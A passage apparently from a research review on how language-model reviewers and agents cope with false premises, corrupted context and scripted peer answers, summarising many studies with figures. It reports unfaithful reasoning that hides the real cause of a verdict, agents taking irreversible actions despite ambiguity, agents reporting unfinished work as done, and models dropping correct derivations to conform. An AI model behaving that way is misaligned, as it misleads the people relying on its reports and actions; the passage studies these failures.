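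The reviewers could use a true statement when given one. Guo and colleagues removed a single branch of logic from each of 15 correct patches. Llama caught 7% of these defects with the ordinary structured packet and all of them when the packet named the missing branch. However, it is hard to get such a statement without already knowing what the defect is.

To see how much an automatic system could achieve, Guo and colleagues had a language model write new tests. They kept a test only if it failed on the code before the patch, which suggests that it checks the missing behaviour. Rejecting a patch because it still failed the test was correct 82% of the time, but accepting one because it passed was correct only 30% of the time, since one test may cover only part of what the issue asks for. On 121 patches, the full system, which sent undecided cases to Llama 3.1 8B, caught 76% of the defects but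 rejected 66% of the acceptable patches. Llama produced 19 of the 21 false alarms.

### Checking a step against the premises it cites

Two older methods are meant to make the reasoning itself easier to check. The first is Natural Program, the numbered format that Ling and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each step cites only the premises it needs, and the checker receives only the step and those premises.

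To test whether irrelevant premises really distract the checker, Ling and colleagues gave it either all the available premises or only the cited ones.

| What the checker sees | Faulty chains caught | Valid chains rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All premises, with a worked example | 48% | 34% |
| Cited premises, without a worked example | 31% | 25% |
| Cited premises, with a worked example | 54% | 15% |

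Citing premises cut false alarms by more than half and slightly raised the catch rate. This is direct evidence that an explicit list of premises helps the checker, though not necessarily the model that writes the list.

The check can be too strict. One problem states that 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The model correctly subtracted 0.35 from 0.81 but cited only the premise about April, not the one that gives the March figure. The checker therefore rejected the step, and a correct answer was lost. Partly because of cases like this, filtering out the rejected chains slightly lowered the accuracy of the final answers.

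The checker can also miss a misread question. In another problem, Melanie had 10 quarters and 17 pennies and then received more pennies, and the model had to find how many pennies she has now. It converted the quarters into 250 pennies. The premise was true and the arithmetic was correct, but the question was about coins, not their value, and the checker missed the error. The checker also caught only 6% of the faulty chains in a task that requires joining the last letters of several words. Each step in that task depends on all the earlier ones, so citing only the premises a step needs leaves out little of the earlier reasoning.

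A false premise in the question would be at least as hard to catch, because the checker tests only whether the later steps follow from the list.

### Turning claims into logical facts

Sistla and colleagues replace the model that checks the reasoning with a logic program. An agent first explains its answer in prose. A language model then translates the explanation into facts, using a fixed vocabulary, and the program applies rules to them. A complete check would have to establish two things:

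1. code ⇒ claims (what the agent says about the code is true)
2. claims ⇒ answer (what the agent says is enough to prove its answer)

The second condition corresponds to validity, and an argument that meets both conditions is sound. Sistla and colleagues check only the second and leave the first for future work, so a false premise could pass their check too.

They tested the method on 20 bugs in which a program uses a value that nothing has set. To prove an explanation, the program needs facts that form a chain:

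uninitialized(x) ∧ flow(x, y) ∧ use(y)

The first fact is that x has no value at some point in the code. The second is that whatever x contains reaches y, and the third is that the program uses y. The agent, which ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, explained each bug five times, and human reviewers judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The logic program proved 18 of these at first. Many proofs failed because the translation left out facts that were in the explanation. Translating each explanation five times and combining the results raised the total to 36, covering 13 of the 20 bugs.

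The program approved none of the 12 flawed explanations. Sistla and colleagues call this perfect precision, but with so few cases, the true rate of wrong approvals could be as high as about 22%. Combining translations also carries a risk, because the proof requires only that a suitable chain exists, so an extra false fact can complete a chain but never break one. Comparing the facts with the code would remove this risk.

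The method was also useful for judging whether two programs are equivalent. One agent claimed that two functions, `has_value()` and `IsEmpty()`, always give opposite answers because that is the usual convention in C++. It repeated the claim even after seeing the functions' definitions, which did not support it. In a formal translation, calls to differently named functions appear as different facts, so any assumption about how the functions are related has to be stated separately. On the equivalence questions described earlier, the check still missed two of the agent's eight wrong judgments. It could not be expected to catch a false claim about how the two functions are related, since whether the claim is true again depends on the code.

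### Whether the explanation gives the real reason

All these checks test whether a statement is true or whether a conclusion follows from it. A statement can pass both checks and still have had nothing to do with the model's answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reports what led to the answer. GPT-4o's reasoning was unfaithful in the CodeCrash example, where the model followed a false comment without mentioning it.

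Jin and Chen designed their experiment to measure bias in code review, but like CodeCrash, it changed a possible cause of the answer and kept the task the same. GPT-4o judged the same 164 correct HumanEval programs each time, and its rejections rose from 43 to 120 when the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix. At least 77 programs therefore went from accepted to rejected, too many for random variation between runs to explain. GPT-4o had to explain these rejections by pointing to faults in the programs. A reviewer who checked an alleged fault could discover that it did not exist, but could not tell from this that the request for an explanation and a fix had changed the verdict.

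Checking whether an explanation agrees with its verdict would seldom help, because in most false rejections the explanation agreed with the wrong verdict. Contradictions ranged from 61 for GPT-4o (about 2%) to 158 for Mistral (about 6%), out of more than 2,800 answers each. When the models contradicted themselves, GPT-4o mostly rejected code that its explanation supported, and Gemini usually accepted programs while describing defects in them.

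Hu and colleagues argue that models often recognise a familiar pattern, decide the code is vulnerable, and then write a trace to justify the decision. They compared the records for 777 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions. In 57% of pairs, the verdict failed to agree with the record for both versions. This fits their explanation, but the two functions in a pair are usually almost identical, so a model that based its verdict on a careless trace would also repeat its mistakes.

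An experiment could help distinguish these explanations. The experimenter would reverse one premise in a half-finished record, for example by changing a variable's state from freed to allocated, and let the model write the rest. If the model still reached the verdict that depended on the original premise, it had not derived that verdict from the written premises. Hu and colleagues already have a program that makes such changes, but they use it only to test the judges.

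## Agents that act on faulty information

When a reviewer accepts a false premise, the verdict is wrong, but someone may still catch the error before it matters. An agent that accepts the same premise may edit a file or cancel a booking, and its next steps build on that change. The premise is then part of the agent's working state, with nothing to mark it as unchecked.

An agent can also judge actions well and still act badly. For *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) built 656 cases from fields such as customer service, finance and healthcare. In 86 cases, the model only judges whether a proposed action should be allowed, blocked or deferred. In another 131, it has to investigate with tools and then take exactly one correct action. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, judged 97.7% of the first group correctly but succeeded in only 60.3% of the second. Across all ten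 combinations of model and harness, scores ranged from 78% to 98% for judging and from 31% to 61% for acting.

Part of this gap comes from stricter scoring, which applies grounding to actions. An action counts as supported only if the agent established every required fact before acting. Suppose an agent has to refund a duplicate charge, C2, and has read that a different charge, C1, was $49.99. Refunding $49.99 for C2 fails the test even if the amount is right, because the agent never looked up C2. Agents often stopped investigating too early or acted before they had the evidence. Once they had it, they usually carried out a single action correctly. Lin and colleagues compared models and harnesses, not ways of reasoning, so their study doesn't test whether a different reasoning format might prevent these failures.

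### Requiring an agent to trace the code

*Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* does test such a format. Its observational part covers 7,955 runs in which six agent systems tried to fix real software issues. In 66.95% of the runs, the agent reasoned about what the code would do, for example by following a variable or predicting which branch would execute. Agents resolved 69.84% of issues in runs with this reasoning and 50.81% in runs without it.

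That 19-point difference is weak evidence of causation, because it pools systems that differ in many ways. One of them, ExpeRepair, requires an analysis at every stage, so all its runs count as containing code reasoning, whatever makes them succeed or fail. Within single systems, the association was very strong for mini-SWE-Agent but only just significant for the other three that had enough data. Even within one system, a stronger model may both write more about the code and fix more bugs. An agent that has already found the faulty function also has more to reason about than one still searching for it. Difficulty probably shrinks the difference, since agents reasoned about code more often on hard issues (70.5%) than on easy ones (63.9%). The count also includes incorrect reasoning.

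The intervention is an agent system called DeskCheck. After exploring the repository, the agent has to reason about the code's behaviour in four stages:

1. **Localization.** The system maps which functions call which and selects a few paths through them. For each path, the agent predicts an input that would trigger it, writes an execution trace, and marks where the behaviour departs from what the issue asks for.
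2. **Repair.** The agent writes a patch, predicts some inputs and their correct outputs, traces the patch on them and revises it if they don't match.
3. **Audit.** In a fresh context, the agent lists the requirements in the issue and traces the patch against each one.
4. **Validation.** The agent works out more inputs and expected outputs, including unusual cases, then turns them into real tests and runs them.

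The study compared DeskCheck with the systems it was built on, using all 731 issues in SWE-bench Pro.

| Model | Original system | Resolved, original | Resolved, DeskCheck | Gain, points | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | mini-SWE-Agent | 54.7% | 65.3% | 10.5 | $0.41 → $0.52 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | mini-SWE-Agent | 53.1% | 59.4% | 6.3 | $0.08 → $0.10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 42.8% | 51.2% | 8.3 | $1.31 → $1.59 |

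The gains amount to 77, 46 and 61 issues, far more than chance would produce. The study calls the overhead negligible, but the cost per issue rose by 21% to 27%. Sheer volume of text does not explain the gains, because with GPT-5.6-Luna, DeskCheck used 14% fewer tokens than the original system. (It still cost more, perhaps because the agent wrote more and read less, and output tokens usually cost more than input.)

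The study also included a control that Ugare and Chandra's comparison lacks. On 100 issues with MiniMax-M3, DeskCheck without the required reasoning resolved 53, the same number as mini-SWE-Agent, so dividing the work into stages made no difference by itself. Restoring the reasoning one stage at a time raised the number to 56, 58, 61 and then 68. The first three increases are too small to distinguish from chance. Almost half of the total gain came with the last stage, where the reasoning produces tests and the computer runs them to check the patch. Tracing may help most when a check outside the model can show that the trace is wrong.

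A trace can also replace a test that is hard to run. In Ansible, a tool for managing computers, a new function had to raise an error when called from a parent process. The plain agent wrote the wrong condition, spent 14 steps trying to set up a test with several processes, gave up and submitted the patch untested. DeskCheck first wrote the same patch, but then traced a call from a parent process, saw that no error would occur, and corrected the condition.

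In another example, the agent received a hint that was true but too narrow, which is close to a misleading input. The web browser qutebrowser crashed on settings of the wrong type, and the issue description mentioned code that iterates over the settings' values. Claude Code followed this hint and wrote tests for the seven helper functions that iterate over values. It missed an eighth, which doesn't iterate but crashes on the same settings. DeskCheck found the eighth function by following a bad setting through the calls.

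DeskCheck might do much worse if the hint were false. The agent takes the expected behaviour from the issue description, so a false sentence there could affect the traces, the audit and the tests together, as happened with the verifier's tests in *Verification Trap*. The study varied the reasoning but planted no false information, so it shows a gain in accuracy but doesn't measure any gain in robustness. It also didn't check whether the traces were correct. The audit raised objections in 804 of the 2,193 runs, and the repair step dismissed about a third of these as false alarms.

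### A number missing from the plan

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, damaged one source of an agent's information at a time: the user's request, the written procedure, the context carried over from an earlier conversation, or the tool descriptions. They removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or introduced an error. They did this in 25 professional tasks in banking, consulting and law, and in 25 tasks involving everyday software. The average score of ten models fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on the professional tasks and from 25.0 to 18.4 on the software tasks.

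One of the banking tasks shows how a wrong answer can come from true premises. A company plans to buy a smaller one, and the agent has to calculate how much value this adds to the buyer. Investors often value a company at a multiple of its EBITDA, a measure of yearly earnings before interest, tax and some accounting charges. The buyer is valued at 17.1 times its earnings and pays 4.5 times earnings for the target, which earns $466 million. If investors apply the buyer's multiple to the target's earnings after the purchase, the added value in millions of dollars is:

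(17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6

Xu and colleagues deleted a multiple, 17.1, from a plan in the earlier conversation. The number still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open, but the agent searched the deck only for the earnings figure mentioned in its procedure. It also dismissed as irrelevant the user's instruction to hold the buyer's multiples constant. It then multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported 2,097.0, which is the target's price, not the value added. It could also have asked the user, who would have supplied the missing multiple.

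A list of premises might not have prevented this. Both numbers in the agent's calculation were true, and it could have cited a source for each. The mistake was in the formula, which was missing a term because a number had dropped out of the plan. A form with a field for every quantity in the request would have had an empty field for the buyer's multiple, but a form based on the damaged plan would have had no field for it at all.

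Requiring the conclusion to follow from the derivation might have helped in another case, where the agent had to decide whether a company's published profit guidance required an additional filing with the US securities regulator. The altered plan directed it to an internal policy note. The agent correctly worked out that the relevant rule covers only completed periods, but then, without ever opening the final legal memo, it deferred to a draft and answered that the filing was required.

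Xu and colleagues examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after succeeding on the original. In 27 of them, the agent never mentioned that anything might be wrong, and in all 30 it never raised the possibility that its instructions, context or tools had been altered. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was accepting a corrupted value and using it in later steps. Each original task was run only once, so some of these failures may be ordinary variation between runs. The model lost 41 points over 300 altered runs on the professional tasks, equivalent to about 123 complete failures, but only ten of the 30 runs came from that set, so the sample covers little of the damage there.

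False tool descriptions can be especially hard to notice because the tool keeps working. For the model Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a description led to four fewer successes in 19 tasks, while adding a fake tool led to one fewer in 23 and removing a real one led to one fewer in 19. These numbers are small, but they fit the pattern in CodeCrash, where plausible text did harm without causing an error message. Xu and colleagues changed the information but not the way of reasoning, so their study also shows the failure without testing whether a different way of reasoning would prevent it.

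### Building on an unnoticed mistake

An agent can also create the false premise itself by reporting unfinished work as finished. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten models on 280 chains of 20 coding requests, based on the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request arrives in a new conversation, and the agent starts from the code it left after the previous request. Hidden tests grade the code after every request, but the agent never sees the results.

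The agents completed 51% of the chains on average, from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes every test. Cuadron and Gupta contrast this with a 95% success rate on individual requests, but much of the gap is expected because each chain has 20 requests. If each request had an independent 95% chance of success, all 20 would succeed about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The agents did slightly better, getting through 39% of the chains without missing a request or breaking an earlier test.

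Better evidence that mistakes spread comes from looking at the code beneath each request. The averages below are over the ten models.

| Earlier requests still failing | Success on the next request |
|---|---|
| None | 93.5% |
| One | 88.3% |
| Two | 82.4% |
| Three or more | 73.6% |

Chains with several failures probably contain harder requests, which would explain some of this decline. Cuadron and Gupta therefore gave agents the same requests on the developers' own code. The agents failed 9 to 19 points less often there than on code with an unnoticed mistake. When the agents' earlier code had passed every test, they did almost as well with it as with the developers' code (an average difference of one point), so the mistakes caused the extra failures, rather than agent-written code in general.

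When the agents reviewed code for mistakes, they judged it correctly 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Each model reviewed 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones, some its own and the rest by the other nine models, without knowing who wrote them. The reviewers could write and run tests. The lenient ones accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Even the best reviewer rejected wrong code only 15 percentage points more often than correct code. The test was hard by design, because the agents that wrote the faulty code had already submitted it as finished, and few of the mistakes left in it were easy to spot.

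The agents did better when they were told that they had failed. After a failed request, they received a message saying only that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair the code. The paper's introduction reports that agents fixed a tenth to a third of their misses this way, but its later discussion reports a third to a half. Repeating the message helped less each time. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their misses after one message and 54% to 59% after eight. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message.

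Sending the message after every failed request raised the average completion rate from 51% to 59%. Restarting the agent on the same code without the message did not help, so the gain came from the information in the message. But with the repairs, the share of chains in which a working test broke rose by 3 to 9 points.

The hidden tests never triggered the message by mistake, but a real reviewer would. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected one in ten correct submissions at random, completion fell by at most two points. Rejecting one in two cancelled most of the gain. The strict reviewers wrongly rejected about half of the correct submissions, so using one to send the message would probably achieve little. The study shows a failure and tests an outside signal, but it does not vary the reasoning format.

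### Checking a premise before a tool call

No published trial appears to have compared ordinary chain-of-thought with having an agent list and check its premises before each tool call. The closest work is *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In one case, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The search displays one reservation but reports two matches, which contradicts the assumption that only one fits. The agent could open the other reservation or ask which one the user means.

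Across 16 requests of this kind, 36 models took the irreversible action 54% of the time, compared with 20% when the search displayed both records. Most of the models could report the number of matches when asked. Many therefore acted despite having detected the second record.

Zhao and colleagues then added a line to the prompt that limited the agent to actions authorized by the user's words. The rate fell from 54% to 9%, but most models also acted much less often when only one record matched. More reasoning worked better for one model, gpt-oss-120b. It opened the second record less than 10% of the time at low effort and more than 90% of the time at high effort. At high effort, it acted less than 5% of the time when two records matched, and almost every time when only one did.

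That selective caution is possible only if the agent can find out how many records match. Let P₁ be the probability that it acts before asking the user anything when one record matches, and P₂ the same probability when two match. Zhao and colleagues show that

|P₁ − P₂| ≤ d

where d, the total-variation distance, measures how different the two situations look to the agent, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if it can always tell them apart. If a search returns only the first match and gives no other clue, d is 0. A premise check can then make the agent act less often in both situations, but it can't make the agent more careful in the dangerous one.

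The experiments also vary whether the user states the premise outright. In one group of requests, the user asks the agent to delete a folder and sometimes adds that it is empty. In the other, the user sometimes adds that only one reservation matches. The table covers the models that usually act when nothing is wrong.

| What the tool reports | Acts, premise not stated | Acts, premise stated |
|---|---|---|
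| Folder is empty | 83% | 95% |
| Folder contains one item | 67% | 28% |
| One reservation matches | 97% | 98% |
| Two reservations match | 65% | 78% |

Stating that the folder was empty made the agents much more selective, as though they compared the statement with the record. But stating that there was only one reservation made them more likely to act when that statement was false, perhaps because they took it as the user's assurance that the reservation on screen was the right one. These premises came from the user, so the result may not apply to premises an agent writes for itself. It shows, however, that making a premise explicit can help or hurt, even when the evidence against it is already in view.

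Newer models had mostly solved the version in which the search results showed the number of matches. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra always opened the second reservation and never cancelled one without asking. When the search returned only the first match, with no sign of a second, they cancelled it 93% to 100% of the time. Researchers could easily add a required premise field to these tasks and use the cases where only one reservation matches to measure its false alarms.

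Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, use programs instead of a prompt to check an agent's actions. Their agent handles airline bookings with tools that will carry out a change even if it breaks the airline's rules. Four short programs compare each proposed change with the database and block those that break a rule. With GPT-4o-mini, the number of successful runs rose from 74 to 105 out of 250, and a larger repetition found almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test.

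Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's gain came from the program that checks whether a booking may be cancelled, which was right all 161 times it blocked a change. Another program was right only 5% of the time, so coded checks can raise false alarms. Reddy and colleagues found little benefit where the tools already enforced the rules. A coded check can enforce only rules that someone has written in advance and that can be checked against the database. It would have caught the wrong valuation only if someone had foreseen that the buyer's multiple might be missing.

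## One model shown scripted answers from peers

The misleading inputs so far have been statements about a program, a problem or a booking, which a careful model could often check against other information. An answer from another model, such as "I go with (B)", may include nothing to check, so it is a reason to choose B only if that model is likely to be right.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, trace the standard experiment to the psychologist Solomon Asch. In the 1950s, Asch seated one real participant among actors who all gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line. Participants went along with the actors about 32% of the time. In the version for language models, the model first answers a question alone. The experimenter then adds scripted answers from several imaginary peers to the prompt and has the model answer again. Only the peers' answers vary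 between conditions, so differences in the results show their influence.

Soffer and colleagues argue that scripting the peers makes little difference, because a live peer's answer also reaches the model as text in its prompt. Their argument holds for a single message but not for a longer exchange.

### Following wrong peers and right ones

Qu and colleagues gave 2,500 multiple-choice questions to four open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters. The questions came from seven sets and covered science, common misconceptions and logic puzzles. Each model saw answers from six peers. In the mixed condition, three peers chose the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one. In the other conditions, all six gave the same answer, either right or wrong.

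| Model | Right answer becomes wrong: mixed peers | All peers wrong | Wrong answer becomes right: mixed peers | All peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Compared with the mixed condition, unanimous wrong peers raised harmful revision by 47 points, while unanimous right peers raised beneficial revision by only 19. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. However, the mixed condition already favors the right answer, which has three votes while no wrong answer has more than one. Making all the peers right adds three votes to the right answer. Making them all wrong is a much bigger change, because it removes those three votes and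 adds five or six to one wrong answer. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous groups almost every time, whether they were right or wrong, but the other three models followed wrong groups more often than right ones.

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) found the opposite pattern in larger models. They tested 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, each facing four peers. They measured resistance, the share of right answers a model keeps when all its peers are wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers it corrects when all its peers are right.

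On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the models adopted the peers' wrong answer on 22.8% of the questions they had answered correctly, and the peers' right answer on about 60% of those they had got wrong. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the figures were 54.8% and 70.0%, and on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, they were 71.0% and 94.3%. The models may have given up wrong answers more often because some of those answers were guesses.

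Guessing also inflates the figures for wrong peers, since some of the right answers were lucky. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at answers that had not changed when a single peer was wrong. On MMLU, 14.7% of these changed when four peers disagreed. Across the 57 MMLU subjects, models conformed less in subjects they knew better (a correlation of −0.92).

The peers' wording mattered less than the number of peers. Peers who said they were absolutely certain persuaded the models less often than peers who simply stated an answer (18.6% against 22.8% on MMLU). Peers who added a reason persuaded them slightly more often (24.9%), although the reason was only that the answer "aligns with the standard interpretation". The increase appeared in only 14 of the 23 models, but it suggests that a sentence in the form of a premise can have some influence even when it gives no real support for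 the answer.

### Instructions that make models harder to move

Qu and colleagues tried two general remedies. With chain-of-thought, the model wrote a short rationale before each of its two answers. With reflection, the model saw the peers' answers, gave its second answer, and then received a third prompt telling it to reconsider the whole conversation. The percentages below combine trials with and without an authority label on one peer.

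| Prompt | Right answer becomes wrong, all peers wrong | Wrong answer becomes right, all peers right |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 63.9% | 52.7% |
| Chain-of-thought | 36.5% | 32.5% |
| Reflection | 41.2% | 33.4% |

Chain-of-thought and reflection both protected right answers but also made wrong answers harder to correct. Qu and colleagues say that reflection simply makes models less willing to change their answers. Their follow-up figures are a little more favourable, since reflection reversed 48% of harmful revisions and only 30% of beneficial ones. Each remedy also reduced harmful revisions by slightly more percentage points than beneficial ones. But with mixed peers, chain-of-thought did not reduce harmful revisions.

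Hussain and Nielbo tested six interventions. The table shows the change in each measure, in points, compared with no intervention.

| Intervention | What changes in the prompt | MMLU resistance | MMLU receptivity | GPQA resistance | GPQA receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | One peer gives a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
| Question Distillation | Focus on the question and the facts | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 |
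| Empowered Persona | Act as a confident, independent expert | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 |
| Reflection | Reconsider the question on its merits | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | Change only for a specific reason | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 |
| Reasoning | Work through the question step by step | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 |

The first five lie close to a single downward line, with receptivity falling as resistance rises. Whether this tradeoff helps depends on how often the peers are right. On MMLU, reflection gains 7.9 points when the model is right and its peers are wrong, but loses 15.3 in the reverse case. It therefore helps overall only if the first case is about twice as common as the second (15.3 ÷ 7.9 ≈ 1.9). If the peers are competent, they will more often be right when they are unanimous, and the instruction will do harm.

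Anchored Reconsideration looks like the closest of the six to a request for premises, because it tells the model to change its answer only if it can identify a specific reason why the peers are right. But on the multiple-choice questions, the software let the model output only a single letter, so it had nowhere to write that reason. The exception was gpt-oss-20b, which always reasons before answering. Reflection had the same limit, and Qu and colleagues' reflection prompt also allowed only an answer and a confidence score. These results show what happens when a model is told to think again but can't write out its reasoning. They provide little evidence about the effect of a written list of reasons.

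Reasoning was the only intervention that raised both resistance and receptivity on MMLU, though neither average increase was statistically significant. Hussain and Nielbo then divided the subjects into 20 where a model can usually work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, and 37 that depend mainly on recall. On the first group, reasoning raised resistance from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. On the second, it changed neither by much. They made this division after seeing the overall pattern, which weakens it as evidence. An independent rater who had only their written rule agreed on 56 of the 57 subjects, so they don't seem to have sorted the subjects to fit the result. The first group's gain in receptivity is still uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 19.2 points.

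### Why the two studies disagree about reasoning

Both studies found that reasoning helps models resist peers who unanimously give a wrong answer. Their results differ when the peers are right. With reasoning, beneficial revision fell by 20 points in one study, while receptivity rose by almost 10 points on some subjects in the other.

Differences between the models may explain part of this. The larger ones probably complete more derivations correctly, and Hussain and Nielbo found no gain on GPQA, where their models averaged 37% when answering alone. The tasks explain less than they first seem to, because 1,000 of the 2,500 questions that Qu and colleagues used are puzzles about logic, shapes, timetables and shuffled objects, which a model can work out rather than recall.

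The more important difference is probably when the model reasons. In the first study, it reasons both before and after it sees the peers' answers. In the second, it gives its initial answer without reasoning, and reasons only after it sees the peers' answers.

An invented example shows how much the timing of the reasoning can affect these measures. Suppose a model ignores its peers completely in both designs. Of 100 questions, it gets 60 right when it answers at once and 80 right, including the same 60, when it reasons. In Hussain and Nielbo's design, it starts with 40 wrong answers and corrects 20 of them by reasoning, so its receptivity is 50%. In the design of Qu and colleagues, reasoning corrects those 20 before the peers appear. The model starts with the other 20 wrong answers and changes none of them, so its rate of beneficial revision is 0%.

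Hussain and Nielbo did not test the model reasoning without peers, so some of the 9.6-point rise in receptivity may come from better mathematics rather than better use of the peers' answers. Their explanation allows for this, since they say that reasoning helps by giving the model evidence of its own. Under that explanation, though, "receptivity" is a misleading name for what increased.

The fall that Qu and colleagues report has a similar problem, because the questions a model still gets wrong after reasoning are likely to be the hardest. Another possible cause, which Qu and colleagues suggest, is that the model's first rationale stays in the conversation and makes it more likely to keep its first answer. When all the peers gave the right answer, models using chain-of-thought kept their initial wrong answer 50% of the time, compared with 27% without it. Either explanation could account for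 the difference.

Hussain and Nielbo recommend that an agent derive its answer before it sees what its peers think, but they tested the opposite order. Qu and colleagues came closer to testing the recommended order, and their models corrected fewer of their remaining mistakes. An experimenter could settle the question by comparing final accuracy across all questions, with and without reasoning and with and without peers, because that measure does not depend on which questions the model first got wrong.

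### Who the peers are said to be

Soffer and colleagues varied the peers' identities in tests of 12 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on nine tasks. Seven peers gave answers without reasons, and the study counted only questions that the model had answered correctly on its own. When the peers had no identity labels, the models adopted their unanimous wrong answer 13.3% of the time.

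In one condition, a sentence in the prompt assigned the model to "Group Blue". A wrong majority from Group Blue raised the rate to 16.4%, and one from Group Green lowered it to 4.2%, although the groups had no meaning. Labeling the peers as AI systems or humans, or as members of the same or another model family, also changed the rate. Averaged over all three kinds of label, the rate was 16.7% when the wrong majority came from the model's own group and 7.6% when it came from the other group.

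Even a correct peer could make matters worse. When six peers from the model's own group were wrong and the seventh, from the other group, was right, the rate rose to 21.4%. A premise such as "the dissenter belongs to Group Green" is true but irrelevant to the question, so checking its truth would not remove its influence.

Chain-of-thought halved conformity to unlabeled peers, from 13.3% to 6.7%. With chain-of-thought and labeled peers, conformity averaged 8.1% for the model's own group and 5.6% for the other group, and neither rate differed significantly from 6.7%. Group loyalty may still have persisted, because the own-group increase was about a quarter of the unlabeled rate without reasoning and about a fifth with it. Most of the drop in that increase therefore reflects the general fall in conformity. The decrease for the other group shrank more clearly, from 42% of the unlabeled rate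 to 17%. A few smaller effects remained significant, including those of the color labels. The majority was always wrong in these tests, so they cannot show whether reasoning also made the models less likely to accept correct answers.

Conformity rates also differ sharply between the two studies, and the choice of models can't explain the gap because three models appear in both. Qu and colleagues found that unanimous wrong peers overturned 95.5% of Qwen2.5-7B's right answers and 79.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Soffer and colleagues found that neither model conformed more than 16.9% of the time on average, even though the group had one more member. The tasks probably don't explain the gap either, since both studies used grade-school science questions and logic puzzles.

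The prompts differ more. Qu and colleagues kept the model's first answer in the conversation and told it that it could change that answer. Soffer and colleagues started a fresh conversation and told the model to be precise and confident. Asking twice may suggest to a model that its first answer was wrong. When all six peers in Qu and colleagues' study said they were unsure, Llama-3.1-8B changed 44% of its answers, though Qwen2.5-7B changed only 7%. A conformity rate from one of these experiments should not be taken as a fixed property of a model.

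### What a model knows about its own answers

A system might let its models revise freely and then block the harmful revisions. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, explains why this is hard. Yibo Hu, who also worked with Qu, starts from a simple equivalence. Among the answers that a model has changed:

the revision is harmful ⇔ the first answer was right

A filter must therefore distinguish right first answers from wrong ones to identify the harmful revisions. If it relies only on signals from the model, such as stated confidence or internal activity, its accuracy is limited by how well those signals indicate correctness. For example, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. It was then shown three peers choosing the reverse, and it switched to their answer. A filter would have to detect that the first answer was correct to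 block that switch.

Hu used AUROC to measure how well such signals separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Across six model families, the best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89. One filter based on confidence caught about 95% of harmful revisions, but it also blocked most of the beneficial ones. Models trained to reason were no better at judging themselves, scoring 0.64 to 0.73.

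The equivalence is certain, but the measured scores are not an upper limit. Someone may find a better signal, and even an imperfect filter can raise accuracy if harmful revisions greatly outnumber beneficial ones.

Hu also trained a classifier to tell harmful revisions from beneficial ones using the reasons Qwen2.5-7B gave for them. It scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The classifier relied on which words appeared in the text and could not check whether a reason was true. The result suggests that harmful revisions are hard to spot from their wording. It leaves open whether grounding each reason would work, since that would add new information. Hu reaches a similar conclusion and recommends adding evidence before a model revises its answer.

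### A right derivation followed by the peers' answer

A model sometimes does the necessary work and still gives the wrong answer. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) ran 22,500 trials with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These models are much stronger than those in the other experiments. The tasks came from three benchmarks, and the prompt described zero to five simulated auditors who endorsed a wrong answer.

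With two auditors, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 43% on one benchmark, from 100% to 23% on another, and from 98% to 9% on the third. Gemini's accuracy fell as low as 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave in, however many auditors there were. The order of the auditors also affected accuracy. In one case, swapping two of them raised it from 37% to 61%.

Shehata and Li compared the models' reasoning with their final answers. In one condition with two auditors, the reasoning scored 0.68 for validity, but only 23% of the final answers were correct. If both figures are shares of the same runs, the model must have derived the right answer and then given a wrong one in at least 45% of them. Shehata and Li say that models do this deliberately to please the group, but the scores can't establish a motive.

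Shehata and Li also propose a formula for the probability S that a model's own conclusion reaches its final answer:

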